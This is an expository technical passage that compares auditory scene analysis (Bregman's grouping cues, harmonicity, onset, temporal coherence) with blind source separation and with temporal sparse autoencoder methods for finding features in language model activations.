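With thousands of features, the box is not realistic even if no feature implies another. If at most 40 of 4,096 features are active on a token, each with a strength of at most 1, the strengths add up to at most 40, and the same is true at every point in the convex hull of the samples. At the centre of the box they add up to 2,048, so the samples don't surround the centre or reach most of the corners. The corners of the sparse region are tokens on which one feature is active at full strength and all others are inactive. A token in ordinary text has a part of speech, a position in a sentence, a language and a topic, so few features would ever be active almost alone. Nelson and colleagues' condition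 for stable SAEs is less demanding, but implied features violate it too.

Bozkurt and colleagues assume at least as many sensors as sources. Superposition violates this, so the method could at best apply to a small group of features already separated from the rest.

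## How does hearing decide which parts of a sound belong together?

A listener has only two ears but often hears more than two sounds at once, so an unmixing matrix can't separate them. People can follow one of several voices even when all of them come from a single loudspeaker. The ear splits sound into frequency components, and in Bregman's account people separate the voices by grouping these components.

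Suppose that two people each hold a vowel. A voiced sound consists of partials, which are pure-frequency components, at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency, the fundamental. If one voice has a fundamental of 200 Hz and the other 310 Hz, the mixture contains partials at

200, 310, 400, 600, 620, 800, 930, 1,000, 1,200, 1,240 Hz

and so on. Nothing in the list shows which voice a partial came from. The ear doesn't even deliver the whole list. Near 600 Hz its filters are roughly 90 Hz wide, so the partials at 600 and 620 Hz arrive largely as one component that gets louder and softer 20 times a second.

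### Streams, built-in rules and learned ones

Bregman calls the mental representation of one source an auditory stream. A listener needs two kinds of grouping to follow a conversation. Simultaneous grouping sorts components that are present at the same moment, such as the partials above. Sequential grouping links sounds over time, such as the successive syllables of one speaker.

Bregman also distinguishes primitive grouping from grouping that relies on learned patterns, or schemas. Primitive grouping uses regularities that hold for almost any sound, "in deserts, jungles, households, in music, speech, and on Mars". Evolution could have built these into the nervous system, so he expects to find them in infants and other animals. Schemas cover narrower regularities, such as the words of a language, musical keys or the voice of one's own child. Cherry's listener, who completed clichés from a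 word or two, was using schemas.

Listeners can use schemas to group the parts of a sound when the primitive cues are missing. Researchers can replace a spoken sentence with three whistles that follow the main resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. Many listeners still understand the words, even though the whistles' frequencies are not multiples of one fundamental.

### Harmonicity

Vocal folds and violin strings vibrate in a repeating pattern, and any repeating waveform is a sum of partials at whole-number multiples of one fundamental frequency. Partials that fit such a series therefore probably share a source. This evidence is weaker at higher frequencies, where more partials fit by chance. A randomly placed partial near 600 Hz has about a 6% chance of lying within 1% of a multiple of 200 Hz, but near 2,000 Hz the chance is 20%. The ninth partial of the 310 Hz voice, at 2,790 Hz, is only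 0.4% away from a multiple of 200 Hz, so a listener relying on harmonicity alone could assign it to the wrong voice.

The standard experiment moves one partial out of place. Bregman and Woszczyk's *Controlling the Perceptual Organization of Sound* describes a demonstration in which the third partial of a tone stays fixed while the others move down in steps of 1%. The third partial gradually becomes audible as a separate tone, then blends back in when the others return. In 1986 the hearing researcher Brian Moore and two colleagues found that a shift of roughly 2% was enough to make most lower partials stand out. For the 200 Hz voice's partial at 600 Hz, that would be about 12 Hz.

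This cue should make the two voices in the example easy to separate. Deutsch (1998), in *The Psychology of Hearing*, reports that two voices separate best once their fundamentals are one to three semitones apart, and the fundamentals here, 200 and 310 Hz, are about 7.6 semitones apart. But a larger difference isn't always better. If the second speaker moves from 310 to 300 Hz, the fundamentals have a ratio of 3:2, and every second partial of the higher voice coincides with a partial of the lower one. Bregman and Woszczyk report that tones in such simple ratios tend to blend.

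Harmonicity doesn't help group the sounds of footsteps or air conditioners, which have no fundamental. It can also bind partials that no natural source would produce together. Bregman describes tones with components at 230, 430, 630 and 830 Hz, which are spaced 200 Hz apart but are not multiples of 200 Hz. Listeners still find it hard to hear one component separately when it fits the spacing. He suspects that the even spacing triggers a mechanism that evolved for harmonic sounds.

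### Common onset and offset

When a speaker starts a vowel, all its partials start at nearly the same time, while unrelated sounds rarely start together. If two sounds each begin at a random moment within the same second, the chance that they begin within 10 milliseconds of each other is about 2%. Bregman and Woszczyk write that a difference of more than a few milliseconds in start time counts as evidence for separate sources.

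*Listening with generative models* (Cusimano, Hewitt and McDermott) describes a 1984 experiment by Darwin and Sutherland that set this cue against harmonicity. It used a range of vowels between those of "bit" and "bet", which differ in their first formant, the lowest peak in the spectrum. The experimenters raised this formant from 375 to 500 Hz in seven steps, and at some point listeners began to hear the vowel of "bet". Adding a pure tone at 500 Hz, the frequency of one of the vowel's harmonics, made them switch earlier, because the extra energy raised the formant's apparent frequency.

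The experimenters then started the added tone 32 or 240 milliseconds before the vowel. The switch moved back to about where it had been without the tone, although the frequencies and strengths during the vowel were the same. Listeners had evidently assigned the tone to another source and left it out when they judged the vowel. The experiment had only six listeners, but it measured grouping indirectly, through the vowel they heard, so it didn't depend on their opinion about how many sounds there were.

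Echoes blur the start of a sound, so shared onset is a weaker grouping cue in a reverberant room. It also misleads when separate sources start together, as in a choir.

### Shared changes in loudness and frequency

The partials of a voice usually get louder and softer together because the same breath drives them. Their frequencies also rise and fall together. If the 200 Hz voice rises by 1%, its first three partials move to 202, 404 and 606 Hz, while the other voice's partials stay where they are.

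Switching one partial of a steady tone on and off makes it stand out, even though it stays in tune with the others. In an experiment that Cusimano and colleagues cite, three listeners could accurately match the pitch of the switched partial for partials up to the tenth. Shared changes in loudness can also help listeners hear a faint tone in noise. The tone normally gets harder to hear as the noise's band of frequencies widens, until further widening makes no difference. But if all the noise gets louder and softer together, a wide enough band makes the tone easier to hear. The outer parts of the noise seem to group with the part that covers the tone, which helps listeners separate the tone from it.

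The evidence for shared frequency changes as a grouping cue is weaker. In a well-known demonstration, the even-numbered partials of a tone wobble in frequency while the odd-numbered ones stay still, and listeners hear two sounds. But the wobbling partials also drift out of tune with the others, so harmonicity could explain the result. Cusimano and colleagues had planned to include a version with inharmonic sounds, where harmonicity couldn't be the explanation, but dropped it because the effect was subtle and they doubted that untrained listeners would hear it.

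Parts of one source can also change differently. After an impact, some frequencies die away faster than others, yet people hear a single knock.

### Direction

Sounds from different directions reach the two ears at slightly different times and levels, and components from one source should share these differences. But Bregman calls direction a weak cue for separating simultaneous components, compared with differences in onset or harmonicity. Sounds that come around a corner all seem to come from the corner, and a single loudspeaker plays every voice from the same location.

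This is almost the opposite of Yılmaz and Rickard's two-microphone method, which separates voices only by differences between the microphones. Cherry's listeners also found the task easy when each message went to a different ear, but then neither ear received a mixture. Direction seems to matter more for sequential grouping, for which Bregman and Woszczyk list it among the main factors.

### Grouping over time

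Most sources change slowly over a second or so, so it is reasonable to link successive sounds that resemble each other. If a high and a low tone alternate at about 100 milliseconds each and are far enough apart in frequency, listeners hear two separate streams, one high and one low, each at half the original rate, instead of one alternating sequence. Some single sources do change quickly, such as a yodeller jumping between registers or a solo instrument alternating rapidly between high and low notes.

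Whether two tones are heard as belonging together depends on the other tones present as well as on how far apart the two are in frequency. Bregman played two tones, A and B, in a repeating cycle with two others, X and Y. When X and Y were much lower, A and B formed a stream of their own. When X was close to A and Y was close to B, A joined X and B joined Y, although the gap between A and B was the same. Hearing seems to compare alternative groupings and favor those whose tones are closest in frequency.

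Sequential and simultaneous grouping can also compete for the same component. In another of Bregman's experiments, a pure tone A came before a pair of tones, B and C, which overlapped in time. The closer A was to B in frequency and time, the more often listeners heard A and B as one stream and C as a separate sound. Starting B and C at different times also made the pair easier to split. When C was instead a complex tone with a missing partial that B filled exactly, listeners grouped B with A less readily.

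Bregman compares the combining of cues to voting, because several unreliable cues together can be more reliable than any one of them. *Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis* summarises his theory as two stages, in which different rules first propose groupings in parallel and the proposals then compete. Probability gives one way to combine the cues. Using the earlier figures, a shared onset would be about 50 times as likely if two partials have the same source as if they have different sources, and a good harmonic fit near 600 Hz about 17 times as likely. If the two cues were independent, together they would raise the odds of a common source more than 800-fold. This calculation is only an illustration, and although Bregman and Woszczyk propose a weighted combination of cues, they do not specify the weights.

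### Old plus new

If the 310 Hz voice begins while the 200 Hz voice is already speaking, the spectrum becomes louder and gains partials at 310, 620 and 930 Hz. Bregman's old-plus-new heuristic treats the sound present just before the change as continuing, subtracts it, and attributes the remainder to a new source. This makes the start of the second voice an especially good time to learn what it sounds like. The iterative sparse-coding solver described earlier similarly subtracts what it has already accounted for and searches the remainder for more atoms, but it works within a single activation and doesn't need to compare the signal before and after a change.

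A steady noise that increases in level illustrates the heuristic. If the level jumps suddenly, listeners hear the soft noise continue behind a second, louder burst. If it rises gradually to the same level, they hear one noise getting louder. In Cusimano and colleagues' version, the rise took either 1 or 252 milliseconds.

The same reasoning can make people hear sounds that aren't there. If short tones alternate with loud bursts of noise, people may hear one continuous tone behind the noise, but only if the noise could have hidden it. In a 1972 experiment, this happened roughly when the noise was loud enough to mask a real tone. When the noise had a gap around 1,000 Hz, a tone at 1,000 Hz had to be much softer to sound continuous.

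The ear splits sound into many frequency components, but a listener hears them together from the start unless there is a reason to separate them. Bregman and Woszczyk write that "Fusion is the default" and compare it to squinting at a spectrogram until its details merge. Anything that blurs the details, such as reverberation, favours fusion. The high and low tones in the alternating sequence usually sound like one stream at first and split only after several repetitions.

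### Cues from the statistics of natural sounds

Bregman justified his grouping cues by how sound sources usually behave, and researchers mostly tested them with artificial tones. *Early recognition of speech* criticises the general theory for relying on oscillators and noise generators instead of analysing real scenes. Even if each cue works in the laboratory, hearing may use others that nobody thought to test.

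Młynarski and McDermott (2019), in *Ecological origins of perceptual grouping principles in the auditory system*, address this by deriving cues from recordings. The details and figures below come from an earlier version of the work, *Natural Sound Statistics Predict Auditory Grouping Principles* (Młynarski and McDermott, 2018).

They first learned a dictionary of 80 short sound patterns from recordings of speech and musical instruments. They used sparse coding with non-negative strengths, as in the SAE, except that each pattern could occur at any time in the recording. A pattern can capture, for example, a brief click or a few steady partials.

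They then measured which patterns occurred together. For each pattern i, they selected the moments at which its strength zᵢ was in the top 5%, and computed the average strength of every other pattern j at various delays τ. The result was

log( average of zⱼ(t + τ) when zᵢ(t) is high / overall average of zⱼ ).

A positive value means that pattern j is stronger than usual around strong occurrences of pattern i, and a negative value means that it is weaker. With 80 patterns and many delays, there are thousands of these values, and they follow no obvious rule.

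To find simpler rules, Młynarski and McDermott trained a classifier to predict whether two patterns tended to occur together. It scored each pattern against four learned templates and predicted that patterns with similar scores would occur together. It was 81% accurate. One template roughly measured whether a pattern's energy was at high or low frequencies. Another responded to changes over time, so it matched patterns that started or stopped together, and it also detected misaligned harmonics. These correspond to known grouping cues. The other two separated sounds with different textures, such as tones and clicks. Młynarski and McDermott believed nobody had previously described this difference as a grouping cue.

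In the final experiment, listeners heard sounds made by adding patterns together. On each trial, one sound used patterns from the 10% of pairs most likely to occur together, and the other used patterns from the 10% least likely. Asked which sound contained two sources, listeners reliably chose the unlikely combination, and did only slightly worse than when they compared one real talker with a mixture of talkers. When the pairs were chosen using the statistics of modulated noise instead, listeners couldn't do the task.

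The noise result makes it less likely that people were relying on a general artifact of how the sounds were made. The 2019 paper also reports that listeners rely on a cue in proportion to how well it predicts co-occurrence. Together, these findings are good evidence that human grouping matches the statistics of natural sound. They don't show whether evolution or experience produced the match, though experience can change hearing quickly. *Stimulus Statistics Change Sounds from Near-Indiscriminable to Hyperdiscriminable* (Stilp and Kluender, 2016) reports that hearing rapidly reorganises around new patterns of co-occurrence between sound properties.

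The choice of recordings also contributed to the result. The speech came from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of individual speakers reading sentences aloud. Two patterns that occur together in such a recording usually come from the same voice, so the statistics already reflect which patterns belong to one source. Recordings of crowded rooms would also have included coincidences between unrelated sounds.

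### Coherence over time

Listeners can also use co-occurrence to group sounds within a single scene, without long experience. In *Segregation of complex acoustic scenes based on temporal coherence*, Teki, Chait and colleagues (2013) played sequences of 40 chords, each 50 milliseconds long. Every chord contained 5 to 15 tones chosen at random from 129 frequencies. In half of the sequences, several extra tones repeated over consecutive chords, creating a "figure" against a changing background. The other half had extra tones that changed from chord to chord, so listeners couldn't detect the figure by counting tones or judging loudness.

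All tones in a chord start and stop together, whether they belong to the figure or the background, so a listener cannot pick out the figure from a single chord. The only clue is that the figure's tones keep recurring together across chords.

Listeners detected the figure more easily when it had more tones or lasted for more chords. In the easiest condition they detected 93% of figures, even though these lasted at most 350 milliseconds. In a second experiment, they heard three sequences and had to pick the one whose figure differed from the other two. Their sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 0.31 for figures of 200 milliseconds, 1.75 for 400 and 2.93 for 600. So with enough time, people hear the figure as a recognisable object and don't merely notice a change.

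Listeners still detected the figure well when loud noise filled gaps of up to 300 milliseconds between chords, and they remained above chance with gaps of 500 milliseconds. They could also detect it when its tones rose in frequency from one chord to the next, although steeper rises made this harder. These results probably overstate what an average person can do, because Teki and colleagues excluded two or three people per experiment who couldn't perform the task, and kept only good performers for the long-gap test.

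Teki and colleagues explain their results by temporal coherence, the idea that frequency channels whose activity rises and falls together belong to one source. They simulated it by filtering the activity in each channel at several rates and multiplying the results for every pair of channels. Channels that carried the figure were highly correlated with one another, and the strength of these correlations followed the listeners' performance across experiments. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't causal evidence that the brain computes such correlations.

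Temporal coherence unifies several of Bregman's cues, because common onset and shared loudness changes both make channels rise and fall together. It doesn't directly explain harmonicity, which links partials even when they are steady.

### Hearing as inference

A competing approach starts with a model of how sources produce sound and infers which sources would best explain what reached the ear. Grouping cues follow from the model, so they don't need separate rules. Cusimano and colleagues built such a model for noises, harmonic sounds and whistles. Each source produces a series of events, each with a start, an end and a loudness that varies over time. Harmonic sounds and whistles also have a varying frequency.

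For a possible scene S and a recorded sound X, Bayes' rule gives

p(S | X) ∝ p(S) p(X | S).

The first factor on the right is how plausible the scene is on its own, and the second is how well the scene explains the recording. Because there are so many possible scenes, a neural network proposes events, and the program combines them into scenes, adjusts the details of each scene, and compares the scenes' probabilities.

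The vowel experiment shows how a cue can emerge from the model's definition of a harmonic event, in which all partials start together. If the 500 Hz tone begins 32 milliseconds early, a single harmonic event can't account for it, so a vowel plus a separate whistle is the better explanation. Common onset and harmonicity both follow from this definition, and when they conflict, the grouping depends on which explanation is more probable.

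The model reproduced a dozen classic effects at least qualitatively, including those of onset, mistuning and shared changes described above. It needed more mistuning than people do, probably because its representation of frequency was coarse. Six published neural networks for source separation matched listeners less well, as did a network trained on about 420 hours of mixtures from the model. Nobody had designed the six networks to imitate human hearing, so the poorer match doesn't mean they separate sounds badly, but it suggests that a network can learn to separate sounds without grouping them as people do.

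Cusimano and colleagues also tested the model on 50 two-second mixtures of everyday sounds. Listeners heard a mixture, then chose which of two other sounds it contained. They were right about 80% of the time for sources the model had inferred, compared with about 85% for the original recordings and 50% by chance.

The model split chalk on a blackboard into taps and scrapes, and separated a flautist's breath from the note, whereas people hear one source in each case. It also mistakenly merged a clarinet with a violin. People therefore seem to expect that one source can make several kinds of sound, and that its spectrum can change in typical ways. The model does not include these regularities because its designers wrote its assumptions by hand. Its search also takes so much computation that Cusimano and colleagues do not offer it as an account of how the brain reaches its answers.

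### Independent sources, dependent parts

The model makes two opposite assumptions about dependence. Leaving out the number and type of sources, the probability of a scene is

p(S) = p(source 1) × p(source 2) × …,

which treats the sources as independent. But within each source,

p(source) = p(settings) × p(event 1 | settings) × p(event 2 | settings, event 1) × …,

so each event depends on the source's general character and on what came before. Blind source separation mostly uses the independence in the first line. Grouping cues use the dependence in the second.

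ICA and auditory grouping can agree. If the partials of a voice always keep the same relative strengths, they form a single column aᵢ of the mixing matrix, and one source value sᵢ controls them all. ICA can then return the whole voice as one component. The two conflict when the parts of the voice are only loosely linked.

Suppose two voices are each active half of the time, independently of each other, and each partial is loud enough to detect 80% of the time its voice is active. Any one partial is then present 40% of the time. Two partials of the same voice are present together 32% of the time, but two partials from different voices only 16% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The correlation is about 0.67 within a voice and zero between voices. These correlations are enough to sort the partials into two groups.

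As with "animal" and "dog", ICA could not recover the individual partials, because whitening would remove the correlation that shows which ones belong together. Casey and Westner's method allows components within a group to depend on each other and looks for independence only between groups. The link between this method and Bregman's cues is an inference from the assumptions behind each.

Grouping by dependence still works only if the sources are reasonably independent of each other. Musicians often break this condition deliberately. If two singers start together, get louder together and sing at 200 and 300 Hz, then onset, loudness and harmonicity all suggest a single source. Bregman and Woszczyk point out that composers use such cues to blend instruments into a sound that none of them makes alone. Features of text can be linked just as closely, so two latents that activate together are not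 necessarily parts of one feature or descriptions of one object.

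## Can timing show which features belong together?

Co-activation alone is weak evidence that features belong together, but token order could strengthen it. A feature for a paragraph's topic should stay active over many tokens, while one for a capital letter should last only one. Timing could help unmix sources that change at different speeds and group latents that start, last or end together. Signal processing has a well-developed theory of how timing helps with unmixing.

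### Unmixing by autocorrelation

A signal's autocorrelation at lag τ is its correlation with itself τ steps later. At short lags it is high for a signal that changes slowly, and it is zero for white noise. Take the mixture x = As again, with as many sources as dimensions, and suppose that the sources have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another at every lag. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of their autocorrelations at lag τ. The mixture then has one covariance matrix for samples from the same moment and another for samples τ steps apart:

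E[x(t) x(t)ᵀ] = AAᵀ

E[x(t) x(t + τ)ᵀ] = AΛAᵀ

As in ICA, a whitening matrix V turns the first of these into the identity and leaves an unknown rotation R = VA. Applying V to the second gives

V(AΛAᵀ)Vᵀ = RΛRᵀ.

The columns of R are the eigenvectors of this matrix, so a standard eigendecomposition recovers the rotation, as long as no two sources have the same autocorrelation at the chosen lag.

Suppose two sources have lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.3, and whitening leaves them rotated by 45 degrees. The lagged covariance matrix then has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it. The 0.3 means each output still helps predict the other's next value. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3, and projecting onto them separates the sources. If both sources had an autocorrelation of 0.6, the matrix would be 0.6 times the identity whatever the rotation, so its eigenvectors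 could not identify the sources.

The calculation uses only correlations, so it works even if every source is Gaussian, a case that ICA can't handle. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (Miettinen, Illner and colleagues, 2014) describes this method, AMUSE, and its main weakness, which is that nobody knows beforehand whether the chosen lag distinguishes all the sources. A later method, SOBI, uses several lags and looks for the rotation that makes all the lagged matrices as close to diagonal as possible. Any two sources then need to differ at only one of the lags.

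A single lag becomes less useful as the number of sources grows. Autocorrelations lie between −1 and 1, so even if those of 768 sources were evenly spread, neighbouring values would differ by less than 0.003. *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008) warns that methods with only two matrices are very sensitive to errors in estimating them. In simulations for *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (2026), with 200 samples per source, AMUSE's error rose from 0.23 to 0.50 as the number of sources grew from 16 to 128. SOBI's error with three or more lags stayed between 0.007 and 0.020.

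One could run SOBI on a language model's activations, treating successive tokens as successive moments. Like ICA, it would return at most one component per dimension, and its outputs would have to be uncorrelated, so it couldn't recover both "animal" and "dog". SOBI also assumes that one feature doesn't predict another a few tokens later, which is often false in text. For example, an opening bracket and a closing bracket are rarely in the same token, but the first makes the second likely later.

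### Nonlinear mixtures

Timing is even more valuable when the mixture isn't a simple sum. If x = f(s), where f is an unknown, smooth and invertible function, independence is not nearly enough to determine the sources. For example, if we rotate every sample of two independent Gaussian sources about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, we get two independent Gaussians again, but each is a complicated mixture of the original sources. Other continuous sources have the same problem, because we can stretch each one into a Gaussian separately.

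Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that changes over time can remove this ambiguity. Their method cuts a recording into windows and trains a neural network to tell which window a single sample came from. To do this well, the network has to learn how likely the sample is in each window compared with the first. Suppose that in window τ, source i has a density proportional to exp(λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ)), where q(s) might be −|s| and λᵢ(τ) sets how widely the source varies in that window. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

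Σᵢ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(sᵢ) + a constant for each window.

The way f stretches space affects every window equally, so its effect cancels. The network's last layer must therefore contain a linear mixture of q(s₁), q(s₂) and so on, which ordinary ICA can unmix.

The proof requires the sources to be independent within each window and their λ values to change in sufficiently different ways from one window to the next. It relies on changes in the sources' distributions, not on autocorrelation. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes a related method, permutation-contrastive learning, which uses dependence over time instead and can separate sources with identical distributions.

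Both results assume an invertible mixture with no more sources than dimensions, so neither applies directly to superposed features. But text has the kind of variation that Hyvärinen and Morioka exploit. For example, features for diseases and drugs vary much more in medical documents than in legal ones.

### Standard autoencoders ignore order

A standard SAE can't exploit any of this. Its loss is a sum of one term per token, so shuffling the tokens would leave the loss unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, state this as an assumption about probability. Minimising a sum of penalties is equivalent to maximising a product of probabilities, and for the basic SAE each token contributes the factor

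exp(−λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)).

If the distribution over codes is a product of factors, one per token and all of the same form, then the codes are independent across tokens and identically distributed. Lubana and colleagues prove this for four common types of SAE. The claim is a little loose for BatchTopK, one of the four, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch. This fixes the average number of active latents per token, so a token that uses more leaves fewer for the others.

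Standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn latents that contain information about timing, even though their training treats tokens as independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long the signal along a latent's atom stays above its average after the latent becomes active. The score was 1 if all of the initial increase remained after τ tokens and 0 if the signal had returned to its average. The control text joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but broke the wider context. In two types of standard SAE, the signal lasted longer in the original documents than in the control. Codes from earlier tokens also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only if they came from the same document.

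Lubana and colleagues argue that the mismatch with real activations is large. At each position in a text, they estimated the number of dimensions that activations occupy across many texts. Their measure is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where λᵢ is the share of the activations' squared length along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the length is spread evenly over k directions, the result is k. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it grew steadily along the text, while it stayed nearly flat after the tokens had been shuffled. Lubana and colleagues conclude that later tokens need more latents than earlier ones.

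The measure can grow without any one activation containing more features. If every activation contained a single feature, drawn evenly from k perpendicular ones, the measure would also be k. The growth may instead mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on.

Lubana and colleagues also found that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. They projected the activation onto the space spanned by the earlier activations. Some overlap is inevitable, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22%, and more if most of the variance lies in a few shared directions. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so the 80% measures how closely the earlier activations can be fitted to the current one, which is easier than predicting it from them alone.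 When they trained a model to rebuild each activation only from a weighted average of earlier codes, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance.

### Separating the old from the new

Lubana and colleagues use this overlap in a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context can account for and a part that is new:

1. A linear map and a ReLU turn every activation into a code.
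2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and returns a weighted average of the earlier ones. This is the predictable code, u.
3. The method subtracts Du, the contribution of the predictable code, from the activation.
4. An ordinary SAE encoder finds a sparse code v for the remainder. This is the novel code.
5. The decoder rebuilds the activation as D(u + v).

Training minimises the reconstruction error, and only the novel code has to be sparse. On web text the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Lubana and colleagues tested which kind of information each code contained by splitting the activations for short stories into slowly and quickly changing parts and measuring how similar each code was to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

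| | Share of the reconstruction's length | Variance explained | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 74–81% | 11–17% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 20–26% | 64–66% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | all | 60–79% | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The predictable code makes up most of the activations' length but explains little of their variance. One likely reason is that anything all activations share, such as their average, adds to length but not to variance.

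In 50 stories written by GPT-5 with sudden changes of scene, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens came from the same event. Standard SAE codes showed little of this pattern and tended to cluster by word. In conversations, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. Some of the similarity between neighbouring tokens comes from the design, because their predictable codes average over nearly the same past. A running average of standard SAE latents would also change smoothly from token to token, so it would be a useful comparison.

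The predictable code is also hard to read as a list of features. Luo and colleagues found that the full code had about 3,700 nonzero entries per token on Gemma 2 2B, and that keeping only the 20 largest contributions reduced the variance explained from 62% to 29%. They also point out that the attention layer adds about a billion parameters. Lubana and colleagues had trouble training the method on some Llama layers, where the novel code sometimes dominated the reconstruction and the predictable code contributed little.

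Temporal Feature Analysis closely resembles Bregman's old-plus-new heuristic, with the context acting as the continuing sound. This parallel is an inference; Lubana and colleagues instead compare their method with predictive theories of perception and with Kalman filters, which engineers use to track changing quantities. Unlike the heuristic, which applies when a sound changes suddenly, Temporal Feature Analysis makes the split on every token.

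### When old and new features overlap

Splitting an activation into old and new is only safe if the new features don't point partly in the directions of the old ones. Let p, q and r be directions of unit length, with p and r perpendicular and q = 0.6p + 0.8r. The past contains only feature p. On the next token, p has strength 3 and a new feature q appears with strength 2, so the activation is

3p + 2q = 3p + 1.2p + 1.6r = 4.2p + 1.6r.

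Projecting this onto the past gives 4.2p as the old part and 1.6r as the new part. The old feature seems to have grown from 3 to 4.2, though it hasn't changed. The new feature has the wrong strength and, worse, the wrong direction, because r has a cosine of only 0.8 with q. A dictionary trained on such remainders could learn r, which isn't a feature.

The old-plus-new heuristic would suggest subtracting the previous activation instead. This recovers 2q exactly if p had strength 3 before. If p had strength 2.5, the remainder is 0.5p + 2q, which still has a cosine of 0.985 with q. But if p disappears just as q begins, the remainder is 2q − 3p, which has a cosine of only 0.08 with q. Projection gives a cosine of 0.8 in all three cases. Which method is better therefore depends on whether old features usually continue. Bregman's heuristic assumes they do, but many features of text last for only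 one token.

The trained method lies somewhere between the two, because it averages earlier codes instead of computing an exact projection. Lubana and colleagues report that its two parts are almost perpendicular, with an average similarity of −0.02. Projection would produce this result even if old and new features overlapped, but so would accurate separation of features that barely overlap. So we can't tell from this figure whether the directions in the novel part are distorted.

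### Latents that change slowly

A simpler approach is to keep the SAE and reward some of its latents for changing slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assign 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. The high-level group forms the inner part of a Matryoshka SAE. An extra term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. Let hᵢ(t) be the high-level latents for token t of text i in a batch, and let sim be the cosine similarity. The term is

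−log [ exp(sim(hᵢ(t), hᵢ(t − 1))) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ(t), hⱼ(t − 1))) ],

averaged over the batch, plus a version with the roles of the two tokens swapped. It is low when a token's code is more like that of the previous token in the same text than like those of tokens in other texts. The comparison with other texts matters, because otherwise latents that never changed would score perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues cite the work of Hyvärinen and Morioka as a forerunner.

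Bhalla and colleagues tested the latents on exam questions by training classifiers to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. On both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, temporal SAEs did better than standard ones at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting part of speech. When they replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on change, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions.

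The researcher's choice of which tokens to compare also sets the timescale of the features that the latents represent. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one raised accuracy on questions by 11 points and lowered it on parts of speech by 10.

Temporal SAEs have moderate drawbacks. Training them requires the previous token's activation as well as the current one, so a smaller batch fits in the same memory. Reconstruction was at most one percentage point worse than with standard SAEs. Temporal SAEs had 2.19 latents per feature, compared with 1.96 for Matryoshka SAEs, although Bhalla and colleagues say that temporal SAEs split features less often. Absorption was also slightly higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.22. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, but they give no sign that timing helps with splitting or absorption.

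It is less clear that the high-level latents are consistently slow. Bhalla and colleagues scored how abruptly latents change, with lower scores for smoother latents. On Pythia-160M they reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group. When Luo and colleagues trained their own temporal SAEs on the same model, the low-level group was smoother, scoring 0.11 against 0.18 for the high-level group. On Gemma 2 2B both teams found the high-level group smoother.

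*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the assumption that latents for concepts vary smoothly across a text. It reports that they are often active at scattered positions, so it trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that temporal SAEs still learn to reconstruct single tokens, which favours features of the wording.

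Luo and colleagues let training determine each latent's timescale. If aⱼ(t) is latent j's ordinary value on token t, the decoder instead receives a running average,

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t),

where λⱼ is between 0 and 1. A value near 0 gives a latent that follows the current token, and a value near 1 gives one that changes slowly. The SAE learns λⱼ by reconstruction alone. Most latents turned out to be fast, with a small group of slow ones. Even the slow ones have fairly short memories. One for terms from cosmology had λ = 0.918, so half of its value disappears after about eight tokens unless the latent becomes active again.

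In a passage made from four sentences on different subjects, tokens from the same sentence had much more similar running averages than tokens from different sentences. For the slowest 1% of latents, the gap in average similarity was 0.57, up from 0.03 before averaging. The gap for the high-level group of a temporal SAE was 0.14. The subject was therefore hard to identify from individual activations and became clearer when the SAE added them up over time.

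### Latents that start together

Sorting latents by speed doesn't show which slow latents belong to the same feature or object. Luo and colleagues found groups of latents that stay active together while a subject continues, but two features of the same passage can last equally long without having anything else in common. A more specific cue in hearing is common onset, when sounds start at the same time. Applying this cue to latents is an extrapolation and immediately raises problems.

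A natural definition is that a latent starts on a token if it is active there and was inactive on the previous w tokens. For latents that last only one token, starting is the same as being active, so common onset is just co-activation. Common onset adds information only for latents that last longer, and for those the choice of w matters. For example, a topic latent active on tokens 3, 9 and 20 starts three times with w = 2 but only once with w = 15.

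Coincidences are also far more common in text than in sound, because everything in a text has to begin on a token. If 40 latents are active on a token and 20 of them are new, those 20 form 190 pairs that started on the same token, and most of these pairs will be unrelated.

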